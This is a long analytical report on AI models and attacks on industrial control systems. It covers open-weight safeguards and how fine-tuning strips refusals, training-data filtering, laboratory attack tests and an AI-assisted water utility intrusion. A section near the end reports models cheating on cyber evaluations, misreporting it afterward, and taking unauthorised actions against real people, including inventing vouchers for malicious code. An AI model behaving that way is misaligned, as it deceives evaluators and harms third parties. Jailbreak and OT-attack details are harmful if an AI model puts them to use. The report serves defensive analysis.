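A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have US government agencies set the danger levels instead, much as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover cyberattacks, and each would require specific safeguards, which independent examiners working inside the companies would check. The system would classify whole models, so the examiners would still need a way to decide whether a particular jailbreak meant that a model's safeguards no longer met the requirements for its level.

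## What do safeguards achieve when a model's weights are public?

Someone who wants help attacking a water plant can download an open-weight model instead of opening an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. The model's developer may have trained it to refuse such requests, and may run classifiers and review conversations on its own website. But the downloaded copy runs on the user's hardware, so most of the safeguards on a hosted model don't apply to it.

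### What survives a download

Someone who runs the model privately can leave out the outside classifiers, and the developer has no conversations to review and no account to close. The developer can release a safer version but can't fix the copies people already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities.

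Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but users can remove them with a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning). The research organisation RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risks. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, describes removing the models' safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost".

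Attackers may not need to remove the refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits but had no openly malicious framing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

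The refusals probably still deter some casual users. A business that offers an open-weight model to its customers can also add protection back. For example, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. But an attacker has no reason to install such a classifier.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

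Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing documents on certain subjects from the text used for its initial training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on dual-use biology but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many steps as models whose safeguards were added after the initial training.

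Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps would cost about $50 in computing time. The attacker would also need suitable training text and the skill to use it, which may be harder to get than the $50.

Maiwald's team, which includes several AISI researchers, studied models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some without those from viruses, and compared their predictions for viral mutations with laboratory measurements. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124, on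 a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged. The drop was greater in larger models, though much of it was in one family, the retroviruses.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins. This restored almost all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. In its October 2026 summary, AISI called filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

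The computation needed for recovery rose steeply with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much as a model one-twentieth its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even if the cost were a thousand times higher, it would be about $80,000, which a government could afford, though a hobbyist might not.

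Filtering did even worse in a test of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that 50 steps of fine-tuning on related viruses, which took less than an hour on one chip, restored the capability being tested.

### Could a developer filter out control-system knowledge?

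None of these experiments involved industrial control systems, and filtering may work less well for them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Some knowledge about control systems fits that description, such as the internal workings of one brand of safety controller. But much of what an attacker needs to know about a waterworks is ordinary engineering, including how pumps behave, how chlorine reacts and how to program a PLC. A model trained without any of this would be of little use to the people who run the plant.

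Deciding which documents to remove would also be hard. Maiwald and colleagues could rely on a database that labels proteins by the organism they come from. No comparable label identifies the manuals that would help an intruder misuse a dosing pump, because technicians usually use the same manuals to maintain it.

A model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from what remained. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory data for non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved too. The fine-tuned model closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better. Engineering subjects may overlap more than protein families do, so a model that has learned chemistry, hydraulics and programming from permitted documents may need little else to understand a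 water plant.

An attacker can also supply the information that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the relevant text was in the prompt. Attackers who have stolen a utility's engineering files could supply those in the same way, so filtering would probably hinder them less than it would hinder someone who has no documents and asks general questions.

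Filtering training data makes more sense for narrow material, such as detailed technical analyses of malware like Triton. Defenders read those analyses too, but a model could do most plant work without memorising them. Restoring this knowledge to a model might also take more effort than restoring knowledge of viruses, since protein sequences are mostly public and details of industrial equipment often aren't. But if the documents are private, the model probably never learned from them, so there is nothing to filter out.

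### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to change the model itself so that fine-tuning doesn't easily restore a dangerous capability. One technique, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal calculations. When O'Brien and colleagues combined this with filtering, the models mostly failed to answer biology questions even when the accompanying text contained the answer. None of the defences they tried withstood their strongest combination of attacks.

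Other researchers train a model so that what it learns about a dangerous subject collects in one part, which the developer can remove before releasing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer would then have two models, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This resembles trusted access, except that the public model would lack the capability rather than have a filter in front of it. To protect control systems, the developer would still have to decide which engineering knowledge to remove.

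Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will build truly tamper-resistant safeguards, and notes that hosted models can be tampered with too. For now, a developer should probably assume that determined users will get the full capabilities of any model it releases.

### Staged release and testing beforehand

That makes the decision to release much more important. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model only to selected partners or through its own service. During this period, the developer can still watch for misuse and cancel the public release of the weights if it finds something alarming.

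Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

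Two weeks may be enough for a large software project to fix a serious flaw, but probably not for most utilities to install the fix.

Independent testing can take place in the same interval. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government testers on 23 July, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The planned release of the weights was at most four days away, so the finding was more useful as a warning to defenders than as a chance for Moonshot to train better safeguards.

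A realistic test should measure what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, because attackers will use that version. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, but this probably made little difference to the cyber results because the model rarely refused those tasks.

### How far open models trail in hacking

A closed model's safeguards withhold little from an attacker who can run an equally capable open-weight model. Several groups have therefore measured how many months the best open-weight models are behind closed ones.

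| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | Not named | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Not named | 6–7 months |

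AISI's 70 short tasks test skills such as finding software flaws and breaking weak encryption, and each model got five attempts at each task. The long test takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. This range imitates a company's office network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

AISI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months. That slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags, because it did worse on the long attack test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model of its time. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges of this kind and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get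 the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best closed models. On the same range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. The most serious result was an exploit that let the model run code of its choosing. Kimi K3 never produced one, but the strongest models did for about 20 of the flaws.

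Completing one attack in ten is still a lot if the attacker can easily retry, though the test range was easier than a real network. It had a built-in path for the attacker, no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also had no industrial equipment, so the results only cover getting through an office network and give no evidence on whether the model could make a pump or a breaker do something harmful.

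Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show a similar division. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into exploits, compared with Mythos 5's 78.0%. A developer's own figures deserve some caution. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as better than Claude Opus 4.7's, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have seen.

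The research group Epoch AI combines cyber tests into a single index. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index in October, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap may have grown since AISI's tests, but this is uncertain because the two groups used different measures.

### How long can a closed model's safeguards deny a capability?

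Suppose a company releases a hosted model with a new hacking ability in January, and open-weight models are six months behind. Attackers can download a similar model in July, so safeguards that never fail delay them by six months. If someone finds a universal jailbreak in March, the delay is only two months. Better safeguards can bring the delay closer to six months, but they can't extend it beyond that.

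Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing in April 2026. A gap of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. On one exploit-building test, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. If the scores are comparable, the delay for this one skill was about four months, but they may not be, because CAISI and Z.ai ran the test separately. Epoch AI's broader index suggests a longer delay.

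In June, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, argued that advances in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. Restrictions won't keep such abilities from attackers permanently, but a few months is a useful head start if defenders have the stronger model during that time and use it to find and fix flaws. For the same reason, AISI describes the gap as time to prepare.

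Industrial operators can use only part of that time. A utility that replaces its controllers at an even rate over ten to fifteen years will replace about 3% to 5% of them in six months. It can make other changes much faster, such as replacing a factory-default password or taking a controller off the open internet.

Delays in installing security fixes may also become more dangerous. A fix can reveal where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Browser users might be exposed for days or weeks, but plants install fixes far more slowly. Turning fixes into exploits may be harder for industrial controllers, whose source code is seldom public.

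Once an open-weight model has a capability, using it can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at its simulated attack would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

### The case for open release

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the intruder was OpenAI's own models, which were searching for the answers to tests OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. When it submitted them to commercial models, the safeguards blocked the requests.

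According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, including stolen passwords, inside the company. A utility investigating a break-in would have good reason to keep its data in-house too, because its logs and engineering files could help the next attacker.

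Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Trusted access could have solved the blocking problem, but only if the company had been approved before the attack. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own equipment. That is reasonable for a large utility but probably unrealistic for a small one that struggles to manage its passwords.

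Open weights also have more ordinary benefits. AISI points out that users can adapt the model to a particular job, and that no company can change or withdraw it once they depend on it. That stability matters in a plant where equipment stays in service for more than a decade. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

Developers who favour release can also argue that one more open-weight model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Guerra makes the related point that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack. The same is true of a complex attack on an industrial plant.

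The argument about added risk is sound for a model no better than those already available. It is weaker when each developer compares its model only with the last one released. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated attack in June, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 in July. Several such increases could each look acceptable but add up to a model that nobody would have agreed to release at the start.

### The case against it

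Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. The Next Web reports the example of a ransomware gang that can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. Water plants are probably even slower. Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in it. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while Anthropic, which says safety is its main worry about them, sells closed ones.

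For infrastructure, the strongest objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo the release. If a hosted model turns out to be unexpectedly good at attacking safety systems, its developer can restrict it that day, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer has that option, and the only defense left is to protect the plants.

Releasing a model's weights also removes a source of warning. Anthropic learned of the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025 because the attackers were using its service, which also let it close their accounts. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, investigators would have had only evidence from the victims' networks.

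Government rules have so far focused on closed models. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models did not cover open ones. It also reported that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. US rules could do little about copies already in circulation or weights that a foreign company publishes abroad.

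Known attackers have often used closed models despite the safeguards, including outside cybersecurity. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as well as China's DeepSeek. Closed models are generally more capable, and they don't require the user to set up expensive hardware. An attacker who can get past the safeguards, or whose requests look harmless, has little reason to accept a weaker model.

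That is some evidence that open weights have not been essential to attackers so far. But companies that run closed models look for misuse and publish what they find, and nobody can do this for private copies of an open model. Known cases will therefore overrepresent closed models, by an amount no one can estimate. Attackers could also come to prefer open models as the safeguards on closed ones improve, because each blocked request makes a slightly weaker model without safeguards more attractive.

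## What can models do against industrial systems in laboratory tests?

Safeguards matter only to the extent that a model without them could help someone attack a plant. Several groups have tried to measure this by giving models industrial targets in a laboratory, from simulated networks to real controllers. In one test, a model moved a robotic arm within minutes. In another, a model needed an expert's help and more than eight hours to adapt a single exploit. The tasks and the amount of help differed greatly, which explains much of the gap between these results.

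### Cooling Tower

Besides its simulated office network, AISI has a second cyber range, called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The testers give a model access to the network, and it then works alone. It has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the control system, and if it fails at one step, it can't attempt the later ones.

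In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on both ranges. On Cooling Tower, the newest of them completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the office-network range but could not finish Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 couldn't either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These failures occurred in the IT sections of the tests, so they don't necessarily show that the models are bad at attacking operational technology. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives this caution about Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 stalled on the same kind of step.

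There were already signs that models could handle industrial material. Dragos runs a contest in which teams solve industrial security puzzles, for example by analysing malware and network traffic from control systems. Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and briefly held first place. This is the company's own account, and mistakes matter less in a contest than in a live attack because a wrong answer doesn't break anything.

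In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so the control system did not stop it in those attempts. It also finished the office-network range six times out of ten, compared with three for the earlier version. The model had probably become better at ordinary hacking, so it reached the control system more often.

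Ten attempts are too few to estimate the completion rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 7% to 65%.

The improvement within a month was faster than AISI had expected. In February it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It measures length by the time a human expert would need, and counts a task as one the model can complete if it succeeds 80% of the time. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, though AISI could not tell whether they indicated a new trend. The tasks test general skills such as analysing compiled programs, so they are only indirect evidence about industrial systems.

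AISI does not seem to have published a Cooling Tower score for any later model. In July, AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its other ranges as on the office network, but gave no separate figures. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, improved modestly on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models, so three in ten probably underestimates what the best model could do today.

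### Booz Allen's miniature factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, tested models on physical equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, stands in for a manufacturing plant. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the laboratory has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Its network has the same layered zones as a working factory's.

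In October 2026 Booz Allen reported that the models had met all eight of its objectives. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and got into the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. One run went from the edge of the network to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, which would leave staff at a real plant very little time to react.

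The operators told the models where each part of the network began and ended. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that they gave general directions but no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on OT.

People had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. This makes the 16 minutes hard to interpret, because it's unclear whether that figure includes the time people spent deciding. The people approving exploits could also catch mistakes, so the tests don't show how often the models would have broken something or set off a shutdown if left alone. Human attackers made mistakes of this kind in the real attacks of 2016 and 2017.

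The models recovered well from their own errors. In one test, a model altered the wrong version of the operators' display, detected that nothing had changed, then found the version in use and took it over. It also found that a single SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to those PLCs and, in the model's words, "make the operator screens lie". Stuxnet did something similar at Natanz. But as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, the model inferred that it could do this. The test did not show false process readings deceiving a real operator.

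Some defences worked. Firewalls, separate network zones and security software on the computers slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, and InfoCom reports that they blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a motor did not start because someone had set it to accept only local control. The models often found another way. The motor is still a useful example for small utilities, because a setting like that costs almost nothing.

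The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. Help Net Security concludes that the main change was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists several days. Because the models relied on default passwords, the results also depend heavily on how well Booz Allen had secured its factory. A plant with default passwords, like the pumping station at Aliquippa, would be about as easy a target, while one that had replaced them might be considerably harder.

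Because the models met every objective, the tests can't show the limits of their abilities. Moving a robotic arm also takes much less knowledge than deliberately damaging an industrial process. An arm responds directly to commands, and anyone watching can see whether it moved. To overdose a town's water, an attacker would have to know how much chemical the water can absorb, how long it stays in the pipes and which alarm will go off first.

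Booz Allen used two models from leading developers but would not name them, so nobody can repeat the tests or check whether the public can use the same models. The company also has a commercial interest in the findings, because a month earlier Booz Allen (2026) had launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product to defend against autonomous AI attackers.

### When is an attack plan viable?

Frenos, another security company, studied planning rather than action. It tested ten models on industrial systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution, and in October announced that the best ones produced viable attack plans about 90% of the time. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests:

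| Type of test | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions | 13,884 | 82% |
| Complete attack plans | 2,520 | 15% |
| Simulated runs | 576 | 3% |

The 90% figure comes from the complete plans, which averaged 252 per model. For each plan, Frenos gave the model an objective and information about a possible target, and the model had to set out the steps to reach that objective. Three commercial models scored between 89.5% and 92.9%.

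Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, which draws on a report by Axios, gives a much lower figure for the three most capable models. Their rate of full success was between 17.9% and 31.9%.

The two sets of figures probably apply different standards to the same plans. If so, and if every fully successful plan also counts as viable, then between a fifth and just over a third of the viable plans were fully successful. That would fit Frenos's comment that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Suppose a plan for attacking a waterworks correctly traces the route from the office network to the pumps but assumes the intruder already has an engineer's login. The plan is sound in outline but fails if someone follows it literally. An experienced attacker would notice that the login was missing and look for one, while a beginner might not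 understand why the plan failed.

The lower figures may instead come from the simulated runs, where a plan had to both look convincing and work. Either way, "90% viable" does not mean that nine plans in ten would succeed. Frenos says it did not show that a model could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

The open-weight models did much worse. The best foreign one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. The gap between them and the commercial models seems to reflect a difference in ability. Yeni Şafak treats it as a sign of gaps in safeguards, but commercial models usually have the stronger safeguards, and here they produced the most attack plans. The gap is hard to compare with the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured, because Frenos did not name the models and some may have been old or small.

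A low score is also less reassuring than it seems when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, getting a viable plan would take fewer than three attempts on average at 36.2%, and about 19 at 5.2%, which might take an afternoon. Identifying the viable plan among the 19 is harder, and someone who can do that reliably may not need the model much.

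Like Booz Allen, Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers security assessments that use a digital copy of a client's plant, according to a product description by SANS, a security training organisation.

### Adapting an exploit to another controller

The slowest result comes from Forescout, which sells security for industrial and other connected devices. Its researchers had already written a program that used a flaw in one model of PLC to run their own code on it. In September 2026 they reported trying to adapt that program, with Claude's help, to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer.

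Claude started with the working exploit, a copy of the second controller's internal software, analysis tools and the actual device to test on. It did not have the source code or any way of looking inside the controller while it ran.

Crashing the second controller was fairly easy, but getting it to run chosen code was not. Claude spent much of its time on false leads, and several sessions ran out of context space before it found the problem. The researchers had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6, show it where the flaw was in the software, and help it interpret the code. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes of model time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Claude then produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes.

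The researchers then asked for a program that would let them control the PLC remotely, a more ambitious task. During testing, Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

In a real plant, a broken controller could stop a pump, which might be enough for some attackers. An attacker who wanted a more specific effect would have lost the controller needed to produce it and alerted the staff. Forescout admits that the same researcher could arguably have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working.

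The model in Forescout's test needed days for a single PLC, while Booz Allen's models got through a whole factory in minutes, because the two tests involved different kinds of attack. Booz Allen's models mostly gave the devices commands that they were built to accept, whereas Forescout wanted to run foreign code on a controller by exploiting a flaw deep in its software. Attackers rarely need to do that, but it can give them finer control, including over safety functions. Forescout worries that AI will make it easy enough to be worth the effort.

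Opus 4.6 was also seven months old when Forescout published, and was much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. A current model would probably need less help, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

### Rebuilding attacks on a model water plant

Security teams sometimes recreate an attack on a test system to see whether their defences would catch it, but this is slow on industrial equipment. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude to try to speed up the process on a realistic model of a water treatment plant.

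The researchers built a scaffold, which is software that connects a model to the tools it needs. It included ready-made functions for acting on a computer network, so a person could describe an attack in ordinary language and Claude could put the steps together. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour working weeks, Claude made the work more than 25 times as fast.

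That is an estimate rather than a timed comparison with a team that did the same job by hand. If it leaves out the time spent building the scaffold, the first reconstruction took far more than three hours and only later ones were quick. The researchers also knew what kind of attack they wanted, which is a big advantage over someone who has to invent one. Still, the time saved could be valuable to a defender, because a utility that can test its alarms every month learns more than one that has time to test them only once.

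### Safeguards, defenders and sponsors

The conditions varied so much that the results can't be ranked on one scale.

| Test | Developer's safeguards | Defences | Physical effect | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Cyber classifiers off | None | None, simulated | AISI, a government body |
| Booz Allen | Unclear | Firewalls and security software, apparently no response team | Robotic arm moved | A contractor that sells AI defences |
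| Frenos | Unclear | Simulated at most | None | A company that sells industrial security assessments |
| Adapted exploit | Apparently the ordinary ones | None apparent | Controller destroyed by accident | Forescout, which sells device security |
| Pacific Northwest | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A national laboratory with Anthropic |

AISI turns off the developers' cyber classifiers in its range tests to find out the most a model can do. Its *Incident Report* describes this as standard practice and stresses that the public does not get the models in that form. Someone with an ordinary account would first have to get past the safeguards. The Cooling Tower result is therefore best read as showing what an attacker could do after a complete jailbreak, or with an equally capable open-weight model.

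It is harder to tell how safeguards applied in the plant test. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), a separate ranking of models' hacking skills, notes that every US developer whose models it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special access. If the two models in the plant test came from those developers, then probably either Booz Allen had special permission or the models accepted that the test was authorised. In the second case, an impostor who made the same claim might have got the same help.

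Forescout's researchers openly asked Claude for a working exploit against a specific controller, and they report no refusals. The research was legitimate because they owned the device and the flaw was already public, but Claude could not confirm that they owned it. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block such requests.

None of the tests seems to have included people trying to stop the attack as it happened. Booz Allen's test came closest because its security software raised alerts, but it seems nobody was there to act on them. In a staffed plant, an operator who saw the screens change might switch to manual control, as the Ukrainian distributors did, which would make the attacker's access much less useful.

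Three of the five studies come from companies that profit when plant owners worry about attacks, and Anthropic published the fourth about its own model. Only the fifth, from AISI, has no product involved. The commercial interests are no reason to dismiss the other four. Forescout's account, for example, casts doubt on the idea of an AI super-hacker and describes the failures in as much detail as the success. But a company whose models had all failed early might not have publicized the results, so the published tests may be more alarming than the unpublished ones.

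### Models that cheat

A good score can also mean that the model cheated. In AISI's shorter cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some models search the internet for the answer, attack the computer that runs the test, or probe the marking software for the flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others.

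When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

AISI's staff read the records of its published tests by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no reported result came from cheating. The Cooling Tower completions are therefore probably genuine, although the reviewers could have missed cheating they didn't recognise. Another evaluator, CAISI, searched its old records and found models that had succeeded on cyber tests by looking up published solutions.

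Physical equipment makes some kinds of cheating harder, since a model can't move a robotic arm by looking up an answer online. But a model could still reach the arm by a route that exists only in the laboratory, such as a computer the staff use to reset the experiment, and the result would then be weak evidence about a real factory. Written plans can impress graders without being correct, which is another reason to prefer Frenos's lower figures.

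Agents can also act outside the test. In late July, AISI ran a cyber range exercise 122 times with internet access switched on. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents misbehaved in other runs too. These incidents are a clear reason to cut agents off from the internet when testing attacks on control systems.

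### What a laboratory gets wrong

Most of the simplifications make an attack easier. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so it says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It is building harder ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

Laboratory equipment is also unrealistically predictable. A real waterworks may have drifting sensors and twenty years of undocumented repairs. A more demanding test would give a model an unfamiliar plant and require it to push the chlorine level out of range and keep it there while the displays looked normal. Booz Allen's models showed some of the necessary skills, such as finding the controllers and changing what operators see, but their test involved no water chemistry.

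Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI limited each range attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and found that the newest models were still improving when they reached the limit. A well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens, give the model better tools, as researchers at Pacific Northwest did, or have an expert step in when it got stuck, as Forescout did.

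## What did AI add in real intrusions?

In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, had Claude search the network for valuable systems. Claude flagged a gateway the intruder hadn't asked about, which led to the equipment that runs the city's water and drainage. The attempt to get through the gateway failed. This is one of the few real cases in which investigators could see, step by step, how a model helped someone approach industrial equipment.

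### The Monterrey water utility

The utility serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). It was one victim of a larger campaign. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the same attacker compromised 11 Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility.

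Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce structured reports in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote had 17,000 lines of code. Dragos found nothing new in it, because it combined techniques that anyone can look up. But Dragos thought Claude had done days or weeks of development in hours.

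The attacker told Claude to survey the utility's internal network. One server ran software that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment. Claude identified this server as a probable route to operational technology, rated it a high-value target and found that a single password protected it. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and made two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, and that Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached or seen inside a control system.

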